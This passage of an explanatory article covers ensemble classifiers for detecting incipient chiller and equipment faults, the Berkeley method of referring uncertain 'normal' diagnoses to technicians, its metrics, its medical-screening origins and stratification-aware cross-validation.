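# Using ensemble disagreement to send uncertain fault diagnoses to maintenance experts

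## Fault detection and why early faults are missed

Fault detection is the task of deciding, from measurements, whether a machine is working normally. In factories, power networks and large buildings, much of this is done by software, because the equipment produces far more readings than a maintenance crew could review. When a reading looks faulty, the software raises an alarm and a technician checks it. But the software also misses faults, mostly those at an early stage or of a kind absent from the data used to build it. One remedy is to train several detectors for the same task and have technicians check the "normal" results for which the detectors' combined uncertainty is highest.

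*Generalizing Fault Detection Against Domain Shifts Using Stratification-Aware Cross-Validation* (Tan, Jin and colleagues, 2020) sorts detection methods into three families. Model-based methods compare the machine with a physical model of how it should behave. Signal-based methods look for known signatures in the measurements. Data-driven methods instead train a program on past readings. Cooling plants are complicated and differ from building to building, so a good physical model of one takes a great deal of work. Avoiding that work is much of the appeal of data-driven methods.

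A data-driven detector takes the sensor readings at one moment and outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1, that rises with the likelihood of a fault. To train one, engineers collect past readings, label each as normal or faulty, and let an algorithm adjust the detector until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. Programs that sort inputs into classes this way are called classifiers. The two common types in this field are decision trees, which apply a sequence of yes-or-no tests to the readings, and neural networks, which pass the readings through layers of weighted sums. The training procedure does not specify what score a reading should get if it resembles none of the training data.

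### A chiller with faults put in on purpose

Much of the research on this problem uses data from RP-1043, a project that the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers (ASHRAE) sponsored in the 1990s to study how chillers fail. A chiller is the machine that cools the water for a large building's air conditioning. The experimenters ran a 90-ton (316-kilowatt) water-cooled centrifugal chiller first in good order, then with faults they had introduced. *Study on a Fault Diagnosis Method for Heterogeneous Chiller Units* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experimenters made each fault worse step by step and ran the chiller through 27 operating states, defined by two water temperatures and the cooling rate. They recorded 64 quantities every ten seconds, 48 directly from sensors and 16 calculated, according to *A Novel Fault Diagnosis Approach for Chillers*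 (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020).

Jin, Li and colleagues (2019) used six of the project's eight faults in *Detecting and Diagnosing Incipient Building Faults Using Uncertainty Information*. They left out excess oil and a faulty expansion valve because an earlier study had found problems with the data on both. They also cut the 64 quantities to 16, including temperatures, pressures, flow rates and compressor power, and dropped readings taken before the machine had settled. Later papers by overlapping teams use the same six faults.

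| Fault | Normal condition | How the experimenters produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced condenser water flow | 270 gallons per minute | Cut the flow |
| Reduced evaporator water flow | 216 gallons per minute | Cut the flow |
| Refrigerant leak | 300 lb of refrigerant | Removed refrigerant |
| Refrigerant overcharge | 300 lb of refrigerant | Added refrigerant |
| Condenser fouling | 164 open tubes | Plugged some of the tubes |
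| Non-condensable gas in the refrigerant | No nitrogen | Added nitrogen |

Each fault has four severity levels, from 1 (mildest) to 4 (most severe). Levels 1 and 2 usually count as incipient faults, which are early, mild faults whose readings resemble normal operation.

Feng and colleagues class all six as degradation faults, which reduce the chiller's performance but usually leave it running. Normally, no single sensor is enough to detect them. Such faults account for 42% of service calls. The data are limited because they come from one chiller in one laboratory, with faults set at four fixed levels, whereas a real condenser fouls gradually.

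### Misses and false alarms

A detector that answers only "normal" or "faulty" can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a normal reading that it calls faulty, in other words a false alarm. A false negative, or missed fault, is a faulty reading that it calls normal. Write z for the true state of the machine (1 if faulty, 0 if normal) and ẑ for the detector's verdict. The two error rates are then

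FNR = P(ẑ = 0 | z = 1) = missed faults / all faulty readings

FPR = P(ẑ = 1 | z = 0) = false alarms / all normal readings

*Using Ensemble Classifiers to Detect Incipient Anomalies* (Jin, Tan and colleagues, 2020) uses this form. Tan and colleagues swap the two conditions. This is plainly a misprint, because their false-negative rate, read literally, would count healthy readings that the detector correctly calls healthy.

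Suppose a detector scores 10,000 readings, of which 200 come from a faulty machine. It raises an alarm on 150 of the 200 faulty readings and on 98 of the 9,800 normal ones, so its false-negative rate is 25% and its false-positive rate is 1%. Technicians get 248 alarms to check, about two in five of them false. The detector labels the other 9,752 readings "normal", and 50 of those labels are wrong. A technician checking "normal" readings at random would have to examine about 195, on average, to find one missed fault.

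The two errors also have different consequences. In *Choosing an energy-efficient software architecture for building system diagnostic support*, Koitz-Hristov and Wotawa (2026) model how each affects energy use. In their model, a false alarm leads to needless maintenance, perhaps including the replacement of a working part. A missed fault goes unrepaired, so the building keeps wasting energy, which they estimate at up to 40% of what heating and cooling would otherwise use.

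No method in the review is guaranteed to find every fault. The published detection rates it compiles for chillers and air-handling units (the share of faulty readings caught, or 1 − FNR) vary widely. Random forests, which are collections of decision trees, range from 0.17 to 1.00 with an average of 0.69, and ordinary neural networks range from 0.17 to 1.00 with an average of 0.55. Large language models with extra training on the task range from 0.98 to 1.00, while those without it average 0.28. These figures come from different studies with different test conditions, so they are a poor way to rank the methods, but they are a reason not to assume a low miss rate.

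### Setting the detection threshold

The detector calls a reading faulty if its score is above a detection threshold, τ, and normal otherwise. Lowering τ produces more alarms, some for faults that the detector would have missed and some false. Raising τ has the opposite effect. For a given detector, engineers can therefore usually reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms.

The simplest threshold is τ = 0.5. It works well enough when nearly every reading scores close to 0 or close to 1, but so does almost any other value. If normal readings cluster near 0 and severe faults near 1, an engineer can set τ well below 0.5 without raising many more false alarms, and the lower threshold will catch some milder faults that score in between.

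The usual way to decide how far to lower the threshold τ comes from radar, where operators hold the false-alarm rate constant as background noise changes. The engineer first decides what false-alarm rate the maintenance crew can tolerate, say 1%. The detector then scores the normal readings in the development data (the labelled readings available while the detector is being built), and the engineer sets τ so that exactly 1% of them score above it. With 10,000 normal readings, 100 would score above τ. This fixes the false-alarm rate, and the engineer accepts whatever miss rate results.

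Jin, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ensemble Classifiers Powerful Enough*, trained detectors on only normal and level-4 chiller readings and tested them on the three milder levels. With large random forests, the fixed false-alarm rule raised detection of those milder faults by about 15 percentage points compared with choosing the likeliest class. It still missed a great many of them. At a false-alarm rate between 0.5% and 1%, even the best detectors from a very large number of trained models caught only around half of the level-1 readings.

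The promised false-alarm rate also holds only while new normal readings resemble the old ones. On the same paper's second dataset, of wines graded by their chemistry, false alarms on fresh samples rose slightly as the ensembles grew. The authors suspect that the few "normal" wines used in training did not represent the rest.

### Why the mildest faults look normal

When readings are plotted as points, with similar readings close together, normal readings form one cluster and level-4 readings of a given fault form another some distance away, with the milder levels between them. Jin and colleagues plotted the chiller data this way, reducing the 16 quantities to two dimensions. The level-1 points often lay nearer to the normal cluster than to the level-4 points of their own fault.

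A classifier trained only on normal and severe-fault readings has to place its boundary in the gap between them, and any boundary in that gap classifies the training data perfectly. Many training methods favour the widest possible margin, which tends to put the boundary near the middle. Level-1 readings then fall on the normal side. Training does not penalise this, because the training data contains no such readings labelled as faulty.

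The scores give little warning either. In a toy example from the same 2019 paper, the training data has healthy points inside a small circle, severe faults outside a larger one, and nothing in the ring between them. The network drew a narrow boundary through the ring. Only the few points right on that boundary scored near 0.5, and most of the others in the ring scored very close to 0 or 1. The scores were just as extreme in a corner of the map that held no data.

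The same thing happened on the chiller. The team trained an ordinary neural network on normal and level-4 readings, then looked at which conditions it assigned a probability above a 20% cut-off. At level 1, "normal" was the only such condition for four of the six faults: reduced evaporator flow, refrigerant leak, refrigerant overcharge and condenser fouling. (This count comes from the paper's results table; its text lists three, and puts reduced evaporator flow among the faults mistaken for another fault.) The network misdiagnosed reduced condenser flow as condenser fouling and nitrogen as an overcharge, but a technician would at least have had an alarm to follow up. At level 2, the leak, the overcharge and the fouling were still diagnosed as normal.

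Those three faults also lie closest to the normal cluster on the map. Some mild readings overlap with it, and no threshold can separate those readings from normal ones without false alarms. The overlap may come partly from reducing 16 dimensions to two, so it does not prove that the faults are undetectable.

The obvious solution is to train on mild faults as well. Researchers can do this with the RP-1043 data, and *Adaptive lift chiller units fault diagnosis model based on machine learning* builds its dataset from level-1 and normal readings for this purpose. Plant operators seldom have this option, because nobody can collect examples of every fault at every severity from a complex system, and existing records lean towards severe faults. For example, in the district-heating data behind *A Physically Informed Changepoint Score for Fault Prioritisation in District Heating* (2026), each fault's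 record ends on the date the fault was reported, by which time it had fully developed.

### Early faults and unfamiliar faults

An incipient fault, as used so far, is a mild form of a fault the detector was trained on, while an unseen fault type is missing from the training data. A slight refrigerant leak is incipient for a detector trained on severe leaks, but any leak, however severe, is an unseen type for a detector trained on no leaks. The literature blurs the two because "out-of-distribution", the technical term for data unlike the training data, can cover both.

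Detecting an incipient fault and detecting an unseen fault type are different problems. An incipient fault lies roughly between normal operation and a known severe fault, so the training data give some indication of where to look. An unseen type could lie anywhere. Tan and colleagues studied the second problem by leaving out one fault type at a time, training on the rest and testing on the one left out. For the chiller, most omitted types were easy to detect, but refrigerant leak and condenser fouling were hard. Their explanation is that an omitted fault is easy to detect when it resembles one in the training data. This could explain why refrigerant overcharge was not among the hard cases, even though it lies close to normal. The 2019 network had confused it with nitrogen in the refrigerant, so a detector trained on the nitrogen fault may also catch an overcharge. The distinction matters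 in practice because the best way to measure a detector's uncertainty differs between the two problems.

### Several classifiers, and the verdicts nobody checks

An ensemble is a set of classifiers trained for the same task, whose outputs are combined, most simply by averaging. If K classifiers give a reading the scores ŷ⁽¹⁾, …, ŷ⁽ᴷ⁾, the ensemble's score is their mean, and the verdict depends on whether that mean exceeds τ. The members have to differ, so engineers can train each on a different random sample of the data. Each member then draws its own boundary through the empty space between normal and severe readings. The members all agree on readings far from that space but split between "normal" and "faulty" on readings inside it, which gives engineers information that a single classifier cannot. Jin and colleagues point out that this information is limited, because although the members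 disagree a good deal about level-2 readings, level-1 readings can lie so close to the normal cluster that nearly every member classifies them as normal.

Technicians usually check only the cases that raise an alarm. If the alarm is false, the technician may find nothing wrong and close the case, provided technicians can reliably tell false alarms from real faults. A missed fault gets no such check, because it is labeled "normal" along with thousands of correctly labeled cases that nobody has a reason to review.

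On the chiller, missed detections are concentrated in particular faults at particular severities. If they were random, a fault sampled every ten seconds would not stay hidden for long, because a detector that missed one reading might catch the next. Instead, a mild leak can keep looking normal until it gets worse, and by then the cheapest time to repair it may have passed.

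## How uncertain cases are sent to technicians

Between 2019 and 2020, Baihong Jin, Yingshui Tan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, developed a method that gives technicians a second list of cases to check in addition to the alarms. This list contains the "normal" diagnoses with the highest ensemble uncertainty, up to the number the maintenance crew can handle. All other "normal" diagnoses are accepted without review.

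### The procedure

The method needs two cut-offs: the detection threshold τ, and ũ, which separates uncertain "normal" verdicts from certain ones. Engineers set both on the development data before the detector goes into service. Jin and colleagues give the fullest account of the method in their August 2020 paper on incipient anomalies, and it can be summarized in six steps.

1. Train an ensemble of K classifiers. The Berkeley team tried 5, 10, 15 and 25.
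2. Average the K scores for each reading, and set τ to give the false-alarm rate that the crew can tolerate.
3. Take the development readings that the ensemble calls normal, compute a doubt score for each and rank them. Set ũ so that a fraction θ of them score above it.
4. In service, run each new reading through all K classifiers and average the scores. If the average is above τ, raise an alarm and send the reading to a technician.
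5. If the average is not above τ, compute the doubt score. If that is above ũ, the reading is an uncertain negative, and it goes to a technician too.
6. Accept every other reading as normal.

The fraction θ is the review budget. With θ = 0 the method reduces to ordinary practice, in which technicians see only alarms. With θ = 1 they check everything. (The notation varies. The Berkeley papers sometimes write q for this fraction, and the August paper also uses q for the false-alarm rate.)

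The doubt score combines the K scores for a reading into a single number, u(x) = U(ŷ⁽¹⁾, …, ŷ⁽ᴷ⁾). It may depend on how close the average is to τ or on how widely the members' scores spread, and the better choice depends on the kind of fault. Either way, it needs only the classifiers' outputs, so nobody has to label training examples as "uncertain". Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Uncertainties from Ensemble Learners to Improve Decision-Making in Healthcare AI*, describe it as a second classifier on top of the first. Like the first, it makes two kinds of error, sending healthy readings for review and failing to send some of the faults that the first classifier missed. The paper adds that it may have its own biases, and that nobody yet knows whether these offset the main classifier's biases or make them worse.

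An engineer could also send technicians more cases by lowering τ. If the doubt score measures closeness to τ, this selects the same readings as adding a second cut-off for doubt, because the most doubtful "normal" verdicts are the ones with the highest averages. The second cut-off is still useful because it keeps doubtful cases separate from alarms and gives them their own budget. A doubt score based on spread can select different readings.

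### Origins in medical screening

The idea of referring a model's uncertain diagnoses to a person came to Berkeley from medicine. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes, in photographs of the retina. The paper compares its proposed referral of uncertain cases to a junior doctor asking a more experienced colleague about a difficult case.

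To measure doubt, the researchers ran each photograph through one network many times, switching off a random part of the network on each run. This technique, Monte Carlo dropout, produces a spread of answers from a single trained network. They then ranked 53,576 test images by that spread and referred the most doubtful. When they referred a fifth of the images, the network was right on at least 90% of the rest, compared with about 87% when they referred a random fifth. An ordinary single run of the network measured doubt much less reliably. For detecting mild disease, using it to refer up to about 30% of images gave worse results than referring images at random.

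No doctor examined the referred images in this test, and the accuracy figures cover only the images that the network kept. The only comparison with medical judgement was indirect, and involved patients whose overall state was unclear because doctors had graded one eye healthy and the other diseased. At one cut-off, these patients accounted for nearly 20% of the referred images and about 8% of those kept, although each image's doubt score was based on that image alone.

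The Berkeley group first applied Monte Carlo dropout to the chiller data in February 2019. Jin and colleagues ran each reading through the network 100 times and listed every condition with either a high average probability or a high spread. The list included the true fault for all 12 combinations of fault type and mild severity (levels 1 and 2). At level 1 it always included "normal" too, so the list gave a reason to inspect the machine but did little to identify the fault. The paper recommends inspection in such cases but sets no limit on how many cases can be sent for inspection.

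By September 2019, Jin, Tan and colleagues had cited the retinopathy study in *Augmenting Monte Carlo Dropout Classification Models with Unsupervised Learning Tasks* and suggested flagging highly uncertain cases for attention in maintenance and repair. Their wording closely follows a sentence in which Leibig and colleagues propose flagging uncertain cases for medical experts.

In 2020 the group turned to ensembles of separately trained classifiers. In a July paper, Jin and colleagues first used the classifiers' disagreement to make alarms more likely, by subtracting the spread from the average probability of "normal". The healthcare paper, from the same month, instead set aside doubtful "normal" verdicts for people to re-examine. It also defined false-negative precision, which measures how well the method chooses these verdicts. Two papers in August applied the scheme to machines, and Tan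 and colleagues wrote the version for "technicians or maintenance specialists" with a limited budget. Jin's dissertation, *Incipient Anomaly Detection with Ensemble Learning* (2020), collects the work on chillers, eye disease and unseen fault types.

In the medical forerunner of the Berkeley scheme, Leibig and colleagues ranked "healthy" and "diseased" verdicts together, so a confident "diseased" verdict would stand without a doctor's review. The Berkeley scheme sends every positive verdict to a person and ranks only the negatives. This suits maintenance, where someone has to attend to an alarm anyway before repairing anything, and it leaves all of θ for finding missed faults. Unlike the healthcare version, the maintenance version has no second diagnostician to decide when the first disagrees with the model.

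Deferral is the general term for handing cases to a person. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compares deferring cases whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold with the more widely studied method of training a model to decide when to defer. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) also uses ensembles to estimate uncertainty, but focuses mainly on false alarms.

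### A worked example

In an invented example, an ensemble scores 10,000 readings, of which 300 are faulty. It raises 400 alarms, and 210 of these are real faults. The other 90 faults are among the 9,600 readings it labels normal, so its false-negative rate is 30%.

The plant sets θ at 5%, so technicians now also check the 480 most doubtful "normal" verdicts (5% of 9,600), 36 of which are actually faults. Every reading goes into one of three groups.

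| Stream | Readings | Faulty | Normal | Readings per fault | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 400 | 210 | 190 | 1.9 | Technician |
| Uncertain negatives | 480 | 36 | 444 | 13.3 | Technician |
| Accepted as normal | 9,120 | 54 | 9,066 | 169 | Nobody |

If the technicians recognise all 36 faults, 54 of the 300 faults are still missed, and the miss rate falls from 30% to 18%. The model only sends the 36 readings for review, and the technicians must recognise the faults themselves. The Berkeley papers likewise assume that reviewers correct every missed fault they receive, so their results are a best case that technicians who sometimes err may not reach.

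The second list raises the workload from 400 checks to 880. Technicians find a fault in about one in two alarms, but in only about one in 13 cases on the second list. That is still far better than checking "normal" verdicts at random. With 90 faults among 9,600 readings, a random 480 would contain 480 × 90 / 9,600 = 4.5 faults on average, so technicians find eight times as many by using the ranking.

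These are counts of readings, not repair jobs. The chiller data has one reading every ten seconds, so 10,000 readings cover about 28 hours of one machine. A single fault could produce all 36 faulty readings on the second list, and a technician would deal with them all in one visit. A plant would probably group neighbouring readings before sending anyone out, but the published method scores each reading separately.

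### False-negative precision and recall

False-negative precision is the share of uncertain negatives that are real faults. With z for the true state and ẑ for the detector's verdict, as before,

FN-precision = P(z = 1 | ẑ = 0, u > ũ) = faults among the uncertain negatives / all uncertain negatives

In the example this is 36 / 480 = 7.5%. The matching measure, false-negative recall, is the share of missed faults that reach the second list:

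FN-recall = P(u > ũ | ẑ = 0, z = 1) = faults among the uncertain negatives / all missed faults

Here FN-recall is 36 / 90 = 40%. Precision measures how well the technicians' extra time is used, and recall measures the share of missed faults that the second list includes. If technicians make no errors, the new miss rate is the old one multiplied by (1 − FN-recall), or 30% × 0.6 = 18%.

Neither recall nor precision is enough alone. Sending every "normal" verdict for review would give a recall of 100%, so a doubt score might seem to recover more faults only because it refers more readings. The Berkeley team introduced precision for this reason. But high precision is easier to reach with a very short list of referrals, which leaves most missed faults undetected. Jin and colleagues mention recall but prefer to report the number of missed faults left after review, which they consider a more direct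 comparison.

The two measures are linked through the share of "normal" verdicts that are wrong, written b here. In the example b = 90 / 9,600, or about 0.94%. If there are N "normal" verdicts, the second list contains θN readings and FN-precision × θN faults, while the total number of missed faults is bN. Dividing one by the other gives

FN-recall = FN-precision × θ / b

For a random selection, precision equals b and recall equals θ. Since recall cannot exceed 100%, the formula limits precision to a maximum of b / θ, which is 18.75% in the example. Even a perfect ranking, with all 90 missed faults at the top, would leave 390 healthy readings on the list. A precision of 7.5% is 40% of the maximum and about eight times the 0.94% from random checks. Precision figures from two plants are hard to compare unless b and θ are similar, because a plant with more missed faults will tend to show higher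 precision with the same quality of ranking.

### Why the remaining faults stay hidden

The 54 faults left in the third stream are false negatives about which the ensemble was certain. Their doubt scores are low because the classifiers agree on the wrong diagnosis, as can happen with level-1 chiller readings. The average is then far below τ and the spread is small, so neither measure of doubt selects the reading.

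Normal operation does not correct this later. The plant learns from technicians' findings how many alarms were false and how many uncertain negatives were faults, so it can calculate false-negative precision. It cannot calculate recall or the miss rate, because both require the total number of faults, including those nobody has looked for. Engineers know that total for the development data, which is labelled. To estimate it in service, they would have to check a random sample of accepted readings, which is slow because 480 random checks of the third stream would find about three of the 54.

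Retraining does not solve the problem either. Leibig and colleagues suggest retraining the model on difficult cases after an expert has examined them. In the example, this would supply correct labels for the 480 uncertain negatives but for none of the 54 hidden faults. If the engineers also reused the accepted readings as examples of normal operation, the training data would include those 54 faults labeled as normal.

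A larger θ would catch some of the missed faults. If the ranking is good, though, each increase would find fewer faults per added case, because the most likely faults are already on the list. Other missed faults will be caught late, without any change to θ, once they have become severe enough to cross one of the two cut-offs.

### When the list grows longer than planned

The review budget θ is a share of the development data, and the detector uses only the cut-off ũ in service. For θ = 5%, ũ is set so that 95% of the "normal" verdicts in the development data have doubt scores at or below it. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) describes a system that uses the same method to pass a language model's difficult questions to a human expert. The system uses a long chain of reasoning as a sign of doubt. To pass on 10% of questions, it sets the cut-off at the reasoning length that 90% of earlier answers did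 not exceed.

This kind of cut-off keeps the workload fixed only while new cases resemble the old ones. Suppose the plant in the example enters a hotter season than any in its development data, and 12% of its 9,600 "normal" verdicts now exceed ũ. Technicians would receive 1,152 uncertain negatives instead of 480, and probably more alarms, because τ comes from the same data. Tan and colleagues keep the ratio below θ on the development set, which leaves some margin but doesn't guarantee that the ratio will stay below θ on later readings. The workload is more likely to exceed the limit if ũ is set on the same readings used to train the classifiers, since classifiers tend to produce less uncertain predictions on their training examples.

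The retinal study contains an example of such shifts, and it suggests that unfamiliar data can shorten the list of referred cases as well as lengthen it. The team trained its networks on one collection of eye photographs and also tested them on a second collection and on unrelated everyday pictures. Average doubt was highest for the everyday pictures, but it was lower for the second eye collection than for new images from the first. A cut-off set on the first collection would therefore probably have referred fewer images from the second than planned.

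If the development data contained few mild faults and a mild fault then appears, the method should give technicians a longer list of uncertain negatives. But a change in the weather can also lengthen the list, so the technicians have to find out which caused the increase.

The alternative is to rank each day's "normal" verdicts by score and send the top 5%, whatever their scores. This keeps the workload proportional to the number of "normal" verdicts, but no reading can be sent until the day's list is complete. A reading's chance of review also depends on the rest of the list. On a day with many doubtful readings, a mild leak that would normally have reached a technician can miss the cutoff.

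## Building an ensemble that disagrees on the right cases

When the ensemble misses a fault, the case reaches a technician only if the ensemble's scores indicate uncertainty, which usually means that at least one member disagreed with the rest. The members therefore need to make different mistakes.

Suppose five detectors each miss 30% of the readings from some fault. If their misses are independent, a majority vote misses about 16% of the readings, but all five detectors miss the same reading only 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). So when the majority misses a faulty reading, at least one detector almost always disagrees.

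Now suppose that 10% of the faulty readings look normal to all five detectors, that the detectors' misses on the other faulty readings are independent, and that each detector still misses 30% overall. The majority now misses about 17%, hardly more than before. But the five detectors are unanimous on about 60% of those misses, compared with 1.5% in the first case. An engineer who looked only at the miss rate would not notice that most of the missed faults can no longer be found by looking for disagreement.

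Shared blind spots like this usually come from similarities between the members, most often in their training data, as with the level-1 chiller readings. Adding more members of the same kind does not help. Jin and colleagues suggest moving every member's boundary towards the normal cluster, which in practice means lowering the detection threshold as far as the false-alarm limit allows.

### Ways to make the members differ

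The oldest method is bagging, which trains each member on a different random sample of the data. In the classic version, the sample is as large as the original dataset but drawn with replacement, so some readings appear several times and about 37% do not appear. A variant called feature bagging gives each member a random subset of the measured quantities instead. Random forests apply bagging to decision trees, usually with some extra randomness in how each tree chooses its tests.

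Bagging has a limited effect on ensemble members trained on sensor data. Chiller readings taken ten seconds apart are nearly identical, so a random sample contains close copies of most of the readings it leaves out. Withholding some of the sensors from a member probably changes it more.

Neural networks offer another source of variety because their training starts from random weights, and different starting weights usually lead to different networks. A deep ensemble consists of several networks of the same design, each trained from different starting weights and with the training examples in a different order. Each network can be trained on all the data. Some researchers prefer this to bagging because, as Tan and colleagues note in their healthcare paper, bagging has sometimes made deep networks worse.

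A stacking ensemble combines models that differ in both design and training. In many textbooks, stacking also involves training a final model to weigh the members' answers, but the Berkeley team used the term for any combination of varied networks. Mixing designs makes it less likely that all members share a weakness of one design, but it can make their scores harder to combine. If one model's scores run from 0 to 1 and another's have no upper limit, as with some detectors trained only on normal data, a plain average mostly reflects the second model. Engineers have to put the scores on a common scale before averaging them.

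Counting votes would avoid the problem of scale, but it would discard information that the referral method needs. If five members each score a reading at 0.45 and the threshold is 0.5, all five vote "normal", but the average score shows that the reading was close to raising an alarm.

The methods that need the least training get many answers from a single network. One is Monte Carlo dropout, which the retinopathy researchers used in 2017 and which randomly switches off parts of the network. Another, test-time augmentation, alters the input instead, for example by cropping, flipping or brightening a photograph. With both methods, however, all the answers come from what that one network has learned.

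The saving may be smaller than it looks, because engineers normally train many candidate models while searching for good settings, then discard all but the best. Tan and colleagues point out that engineers could build an ensemble from the discarded models with little extra effort.

### The comparison on retinal images

The Berkeley team compared three of these methods on photographs of the retina, because diabetic retinopathy poses a similar problem to a slowly developing machine fault. It has five grades (healthy, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative), much like the chiller's normal state and four severity levels. The photographs came from a public collection of 88,702 images on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The team used 58,125 for development and the other 30,577 for testing.

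The networks had to identify patients who needed referral to a specialist (moderate disease or worse). Mild and moderate cases fall on either side of that cutoff, so a good doubt score should be high for them. To imitate a shortage of early cases, the team kept only a fifth of the mild and moderate development images in the main comparison.

The stacking ensembles had ten members, drawn at random from a pool of networks that had passed a basic quality check. The networks in the pool had two designs and varied in image resolution, training sample and length of training. The dropout and augmentation ensembles each used 50 runs of one network. The team did not test deep ensembles, whose main source of variety is random starting weights. It could not train the networks successfully from random weights, so it started them all from weights already trained on everyday photographs.

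The table shows which images made up the most doubtful 10% under each method, using the mean score.

| Method | Healthy | Mild | Moderate | Severe or proliferative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images, for comparison | 73.6% | 7.0% | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Stacking | 8.2% | 15.8% | 69.8% | 6.2% |
| Test-time augmentation | 30.8% | 15.1% | 43.7% | 10.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 44.3% | 7.3% | 37.9% | 10.5% |
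| One network, run once | 66.9% | 8.6% | 17.3% | about 7% |

The single network's list was only slightly better than a random selection. Stacking did far better, and about 86% of its list was mild and moderate cases. Dropout also picked out moderate cases, but nearly half the images on its list showed healthy eyes, and reviewing those would waste a doctor's time. The methods ranked in the same order on Messidor-2, a separate collection of 1,748 images, where healthy eyes made up 11% of the stacking list and 42% of the dropout list.

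The dropout networks classified images well, all scoring above 0.98 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks diseased images above healthy ones, where 1 is perfect. Tan and colleagues suspect that much of the spread between runs came from the random switching and had little to do with how ambiguous the image was. Averaging 50 runs hides this noise in the verdict, but the noise still affects the doubt score.

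The result supports using separately trained, varied members, but it does not show whether varying the design, resolution or training data helped most. The stacking ensemble differed from the others in all three at once, and it used ten trained networks instead of one.

The methods performed more similarly on completely unfamiliar input. The team gave the same ensembles 10,000 images from each of two collections of everyday pictures, and all three methods gave most of these images higher doubt scores than the retinal images. They conclude that early disease may be a harder test for a doubt score than input unrelated to the problem. A dropout ensemble that reliably flags a broken sensor might therefore be poor at flagging a slight refrigerant leak.

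### How many members an ensemble needs

A standard formula shows why extra members help less and less. If each member's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation r, the error of the average of K members has variance

σ² × (r + (1 − r) / K)

With r = 0.2, five members reduce the variance to 36% of a single member's, and 25 members reduce it to about 23%. With r = 0.9, the figures are 92% and 90%, so the extra 20 members make almost no difference. Adding members can't reduce the variance below r × σ², the part of the error they share.

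*Are Ensemble Classifiers Powerful Enough for the Detection and Diagnosis* (Jin, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern on the chiller with ensembles of 1, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 members. Dropout ensembles performed about the same at every size. Separate runs of one dropout network detected almost the same level-1 faults, so averaging them could add little.

Bagged trees gained the most from larger ensembles. A single tree missed some severe faults, while larger forests detected all of them. A single neural network already detected nearly all of them. Tan and colleagues compared ensembles of one, five and ten models on several kinds of equipment and also found that trees gained more than neural networks. They suggest that a single neural network has less room to improve because it is already a stronger classifier.

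When the chiller ensembles simply chose the most likely condition, they became worse at detecting mild faults as members were added. A simplified two-class case shows how this can happen. Suppose a score above 0.5 counts as a detection, and members' scores for a mild fault average 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between members. If the scores follow a bell curve, a single member detects the fault about 31% of the time. The average of 16 independent members has a standard deviation of only 0.05, so the ensemble detects the fault about 2% of the time.

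Averaging also pulls the scores of healthy readings closer together, so engineers can lower the threshold τ without causing more false alarms. When τ was set by a fixed false-alarm rate, detection of level-1 faults rose slightly with ensemble size instead of falling. The advantage over choosing the most likely condition grew quickly in small ensembles and levelled off at 32 to 64 members. An engineer who enlarges an ensemble should therefore also reset τ.

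The quality of the members mattered too. Jin and colleagues examined a forest of 64 trees, each trained on 14 of the 16 measured quantities and 80% of the training readings. The trees varied widely in how many level-1 faults they detected, and each tree with an error rate below 2% on the training conditions detected more of them than the whole forest did. Variety is useful only if the members are reasonably good, and Jin and colleagues recommend removing weak ones before combining the rest.

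### Holding out whole fault types

Engineers usually use cross-validation to find the weak members to remove. It splits the development data into several parts at random, trains the model on all but one and tests it on the part left out. A random split puts every fault type in both the training and test data, so passing doesn't show that a model can detect fault types absent from its training data.

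Tan and colleagues proposed stratification-aware cross-validation, which leaves out one whole fault type at a time. For a plant with records of five fault types, this means five rounds of training, each on four types with the fifth left out.

1. Choose a range of candidate settings, such as how deep the trees may grow or how many layers a network has.
2. Remove all readings of one fault type, say refrigerant leaks.
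3. Train a model with each candidate setting on the normal readings and the other four fault types, keeping back some of that data.
4. Check each model on the data kept back, to confirm that it detects familiar faults, and on the leaks, to see whether it detects an unfamiliar one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every fault type has been left out once, and choose the settings that did best across the rounds.
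6. Average the five models trained with the chosen settings, one from each round.

The last step averages the models from the rounds, whereas the common practice is to train a final model on all the data once the settings are chosen. Averaging gave fewer misses on unfamiliar faults and did about as well on familiar ones, even though each of the averaged models was trained on one fault type fewer. This is probably because leaving out a whole fault type changes a model much more than leaving out random readings, so the five models differ in a useful way.

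The team tested the procedure on three kinds of equipment. In each test, they excluded one group of faults, ran the procedure on only the others, and measured how many readings from the excluded group the final models missed.

The first dataset was the RP-1043 chiller data, with six fault types. The second, RP-1312, came from air-handling units, which heat or cool air and blow it through a building. Its experimenters ran two units side by side in real weather, introducing faults into one and keeping the other healthy for comparison. The data covers 16 fault types, some of which occur in more than one season. The team treated spring, summer and winter as separate datasets, with 11, 8 and 6 fault types respectively.

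The third dataset came from a simulated power distribution line with high-impedance faults. In these faults, current escapes through a poor conductor, such as dry ground under a fallen cable, so it may rise too little to trip ordinary protection. The team grouped the faults separately by location (three groups), impedance (six) and electrical type (four). An "unfamiliar" fault could therefore be a known kind of fault in a new place.

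The team left out 44 groups in turn across all three datasets. In 36 of them, detectors found nearly all the faults however they were built. The eight hard groups were the chiller's refrigerant leak and condenser fouling, three air-handling faults (a blocked air filter in spring, a cooling valve working in reverse in summer and a stuck cooling valve in winter), and three power-line groups (one location, one impedance value and one electrical type).

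A stuck cooling valve was hard to detect only in winter. The unit probably needs little cooling then, so the fault has little effect on the readings.

On the hard groups, the new procedure produced clearly fewer misses than either random cross-validation or a single random split, with both trees and neural networks. The paper shows the size of the gains only in charts. The groups it presents were chosen after the results showed where the methods differed, so they are not evidence that a plant should expect a large improvement on every new fault.

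The procedure also needs records of several fault types, because it simulates unseen types by leaving out known ones, and it cannot simulate a fault unlike any of them. It does not directly address incipient faults. The chiller data in these tests included all four severity levels, so the models were trained on mild examples of every fault type except the one left out.

### Bearings, tanks and engines

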